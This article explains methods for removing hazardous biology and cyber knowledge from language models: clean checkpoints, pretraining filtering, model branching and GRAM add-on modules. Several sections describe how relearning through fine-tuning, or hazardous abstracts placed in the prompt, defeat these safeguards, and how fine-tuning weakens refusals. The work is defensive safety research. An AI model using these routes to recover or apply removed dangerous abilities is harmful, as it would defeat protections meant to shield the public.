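A developer who knows which slice is most likely to need deletions can put it last. Suppose the next deletion has a 50% chance of affecting one slice, a 40% chance of affecting another and a 10% chance of affecting a third. If the model trains on the slices in order from least to most likely to be affected, an average of 1.4 slices remain usable after the deletion. In the reverse order, the average is 0.6. But S3T can remove only what the model learned in fine-tuning, not any virology it learned in pretraining.

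### What missed documents cost

A checkpoint is clean only if the developer found every hazardous document that came before it. Suppose a filter misses $m$ documents, which end up at random positions in a run that makes one pass over the data. The missed documents cut the run into $m + 1$ stretches with the same average length, so the part before the first one is, on average,

$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

of the run. To be rid of every missed document, the developer has to go back to that point and discard everything after it. The table applies this to the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main training phase.

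| Missed documents | Average share before the first one | Tokens in that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.97 trillion |
| 10 | 9.1% | 539 billion |
| 100 | 1.0% | 59 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.9 billion |

If the developer misses ten hazardous documents and they are scattered at random through the training run, the first appears on average 1/11 of the way through. The chance that none appears in the first half is about one in a thousand. To undo their effect, the developer would have to return to a point before the first one and repeat the training from there, which in a 47-day run would take about 43 days on average.

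Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, derives the same formula and shows that an exact repeat requires the developer to record the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. During the repeat, each deleted example leaves an empty slot with no effect on the loss, so every other example stays in its original batch. X tested this by continuing the training of finished models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In every test, the repeated run's parameters matched, bit for bit, those of a separate run with the same examples disabled.

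When X closed the gaps and packed the remaining examples into new batches, the 160-million-parameter model trained on the same examples but ended up with different parameters. This illustrates why retrain equivalence has no single target model.

The amount of training that had to be repeated depended heavily on where the deleted examples appeared in the run. Deleting a group from late in the run meant repeating 41% of the steps, and deleting one from the middle meant repeating 80%. Deleting a random 5% of the examples meant restarting from the beginning. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, this took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training.

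A developer could try to avoid repeating the training by subtracting the updates that the unwanted documents caused. Storing every update from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run would take about 21 petabytes at two bytes per number, and subtracting an update would not undo its influence on later ones. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) applies a less demanding, approximate method to existing OLMo models, which had no special preparation for it. The method uses an earlier checkpoint to help remove data from a finished model.

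The cost of a full repeat matters most when the law or a privacy promise requires the developer to remove every trace of a document. That standard is probably too strict for hazardous knowledge. A model may learn almost nothing from ten missed virology papers among trillions of tokens, in which case the checkpoint saved just before the held-back data is good enough. The developer needs to know how much ability the model gains from the hazardous text that the filter misses.

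### How well a clean checkpoint resists relearning

A checkpoint saved before the hazardous data is equivalent to a model trained on filtered data up to that point, so research on filtering also shows how well returning to the checkpoint would work. The main evidence is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested a filter targeting knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, followed by a final stage of 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialised text.

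The strict filter removed any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final one. A gentler version used the same filter in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed documents with blocked terms to a classifier, which kept many of them, so only 4.96% were removed. The gentler version was thus a mild form of holding data back, because borderline biology appeared only at the end.

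Filtering used less than 1% of the training computation, and the researchers saw no harm to unrelated abilities. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning the hazardous knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers, over ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-training defences could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text brought the knowledge back in models protected by circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, but not in the filtered models.

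Filtering can't stop a model from using hazardous information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and put each paper's abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. A model restored to a clean checkpoint would probably have the same weakness, which could be serious if the model can search the web.

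It is also unclear how far these results carry over to models that work with biological sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data. Fine-tuning on the excluded genomes improved some of the model's hazardous abilities. But nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so we can't tell how much the filtering had limited those abilities.

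### Branches from a clean base

Sometimes a developer wants to keep the hazardous knowledge for a few trusted users. Filtering then requires a separate training run for each version of the model. Model branching takes less compute because the developer trains one base model without the hazardous data, then trains a copy of it or an adapter on that data. Virology and cybersecurity can each have a branch, so the developer can remove one without losing the other, whereas returning to an earlier stage of a single training sequence might remove both.

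The developer can release the base model and create a branch only when someone needs it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training. It concludes that a developer could teach a filtered model the missing material fairly efficiently, but that this would still be quite expensive for an attacker.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, published in July 2026, compares branching with filtering, later unlearning and a new method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). GRAM mixes the hazardous data in throughout pretraining instead of holding it back. It uses gradient routing to collect each hazardous subject in a small add-on MLP, which sits beside the main MLP in every layer. The layer's output is

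$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, the other $E_i$ are the add-ons, and each $m_i$ is 1 if the developer has switched that add-on on and 0 otherwise.

A batch of virology text passes through the main MLPs and the virology add-ons. It always updates the add-ons, but in the main experiment it updated the rest of the network only half the time. A batch of general text always updates the main network. A fifth of the time, it also passes through one randomly chosen set of add-ons and updates them, so that the model learns to work with or without add-ons. The developer removes virology by leaving out its add-ons.

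Choosing how often hazardous text may update the shared network involves a compromise. The researchers varied this in a model trained on children's stories and scored it by the compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means the model predicts a subject as well as an ordinary model did after 80% of its training. When specialised stories never updated the shared network, the model scored 0.88 on the subjects it was meant to keep and 0.69 on those it was meant to lose. When they always updated it, the model knew both kinds of subject better, scoring 1.04 and 0.89.

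### The comparison with full labels

The main experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens of specialised text, with 40 million for each of four subjects. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The general text included ordinary scientific papers, so that learning the format of a paper wouldn't be mistaken for learning virology.

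The researchers built five versions of the model, one with general knowledge only and four with one specialised subject added. Filtering took five complete training runs, while GRAM took one. Branching and later unlearning also took one each, if the total computation for each method is counted as a single run. GRAM and branching with adapters both came close to filtering's results on general ability, on the subjects to be kept and on the subjects to be removed. Branching with full copies did about as well but needed a complete model for each version.

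Unlearning after training worked least well. The method used was MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set, and brief fine-tuning reversed most of its effect. Measurements from the experiment on children's stories, with four specialised topics out of 48, show the same pattern.

| Method | General ability | Subjects to keep | Subjects to remove | After relearning |
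|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Branching, adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Branching, full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

All the scores are compute ratios. They should be high in the first two columns and low in the last two. Branching removed the most, but it also had the lowest general ability, partly because the branches used computation that would otherwise have gone into the base model.

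The relearning test was mild. For the 800-million-parameter models, it used about half a million tokens per subject, or 1.3% of that subject's training data, in repeated passes. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens of biology in their attack. The test shows that GRAM resists a small attack about as well as filtering does, but not that it would resist a large one. The researchers who ran the test expect that a larger attack would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

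The comparison covered seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with the larger models trained on more text. On subjects the models were meant to lose, filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered model as size increased, and GRAM and branching with adapters followed the same trend. The relearning set stayed the same size throughout, so the larger models resisted relearning better partly because the attack on them was relatively smaller. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

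This experiment is relevant to data order because the branches learned the specialised text last, while GRAM's model learned it throughout pretraining. The researchers found little difference between separating the data, ordering it and mixing it, although they had reason to expect that late specialised training would damage general ability.

That finding may depend on how little specialised text there was, since it made up only 1% of the data and the models made one pass over it. The researchers warn that the methods may diverge with more specialised data or several passes. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter, designed to remove too much rather than too little, caught over 8% of documents. A developer who held back that many would have a much larger final stage containing a lot of harmless biology, and would lose all of it by returning to the model from before that stage.

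### When half the labels are missing

The results change when the developer can't identify all the hazardous text. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, the researchers hid the labels of half the training data. Filtering and branching treated the unlabelled text as safe, so the base model trained on unlabelled virology. With GRAM, unlabelled text updated the whole network, including every add-on.

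After removal, GRAM scored 0.60 on the specialised subjects, while filtering and branching with adapters both scored 0.85. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, 0.96 compared with 0.99. At this size, each subject had about 20 million tokens, so roughly 10 million unlabelled tokens per subject were enough to give the filtered and branched models much of the unwanted ability.

Branching can't fix this, because switching off a branch removes only what the developer put there. Going back to the checkpoint from before the branch wouldn't help either, because the model had already trained on the unlabelled text by then. The researchers attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption, but they haven't tested this directly. They also had to make the add-ons much smaller for GRAM to work well here. The scores were taken before any relearning, so an attacker might still recover some of what GRAM appears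 to have removed.

Hiding labels at random is also an easier test than real labelling mistakes would be. A random half of the virology papers still covers every part of the subject, so the add-ons can learn features that are useful for the other half. A real classifier might consistently miss one kind of document, such as laboratory protocols in Russian, and the add-ons might then learn little that helps them absorb those documents.

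### What the model can work out from safe text

Barez and colleagues' warning applies even if every label is correct, because a model may infer a dangerous ability from harmless material. In the experiment on children's stories, filtered models predicted text on the missing topics as well as an ordinary model 78% of the way through training. Most of that ability probably came from knowing English and the conventions of storytelling. The researchers suggest that this is why the gap in knowledge is clearer in larger models, which learn more from specialised text beyond the general structure of the language.

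Virology overlaps much more with useful biology than one topic of children's stories does with another. We can't tell from a model's loss on a set of papers whether it has worked out a dangerous step from cell biology textbooks. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* acknowledges that no method may be able to separate two abilities that overlap heavily. A LessWrong discussion, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises the same concern about future models. If a model can re-derive missing knowledge while it works, a clean checkpoint only delays the danger.

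### Do the branches learn well enough?

Late placement can also leave trusted users with a weaker model. Kim and colleagues found that late OLMo checkpoints learned new facts less well than early ones, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* found that mixing specialised text into pretraining gave better results than saving all of it for fine-tuning. An adapter is further limited by having far fewer parameters than the full model.

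*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* includes a small test of this effect at 200 million parameters. Branches with adapters scored 0.90 on the subjects they were meant to keep, compared with 1.00 for a model that saw the same kinds of text mixed throughout pretraining and 1.11 for GRAM. After removal, the branched model scored 0.61 on the specialised subjects and GRAM scored 0.69. In this test, late placement therefore gave cleaner removal but somewhat weaker learning. However, each method was run only once, and in the experiment on children's stories, full-copy branches learned the specialised topics better than ordinary training did.

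The main SGTM model that Shilov and colleagues trained on Wikipedia had learned little biology even before the deletion, but GRAM's add-ons, when switched on, brought its model close to ordinary performance on each subject. GRAM also kept its virology score with all four add-ons switched on, although it had never been trained that way. The branched model generally got worse when several adapters were active at once.

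### Post-training every version

If the developer creates the branches before post-training, each branch needs its own post-training. Four specialised subjects give 16 possible combinations, so the repeated post-training could use up much of the saving from sharing a base model.

The developer could instead post-train the base model once and add the hazardous subjects afterwards. But fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken refusals, as Sam and colleagues found with school mathematics, so the version with the most dangerous knowledge might be the least likely to refuse a harmful request.

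GRAM would allow a developer to post-train the whole model together, but the researchers don't know whether the separation would survive. If the add-ons are on during post-training, the shared network may come to depend on them. If they are off, they may no longer work with the shared network after it changes. Anthropic, which took part in the work, has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.
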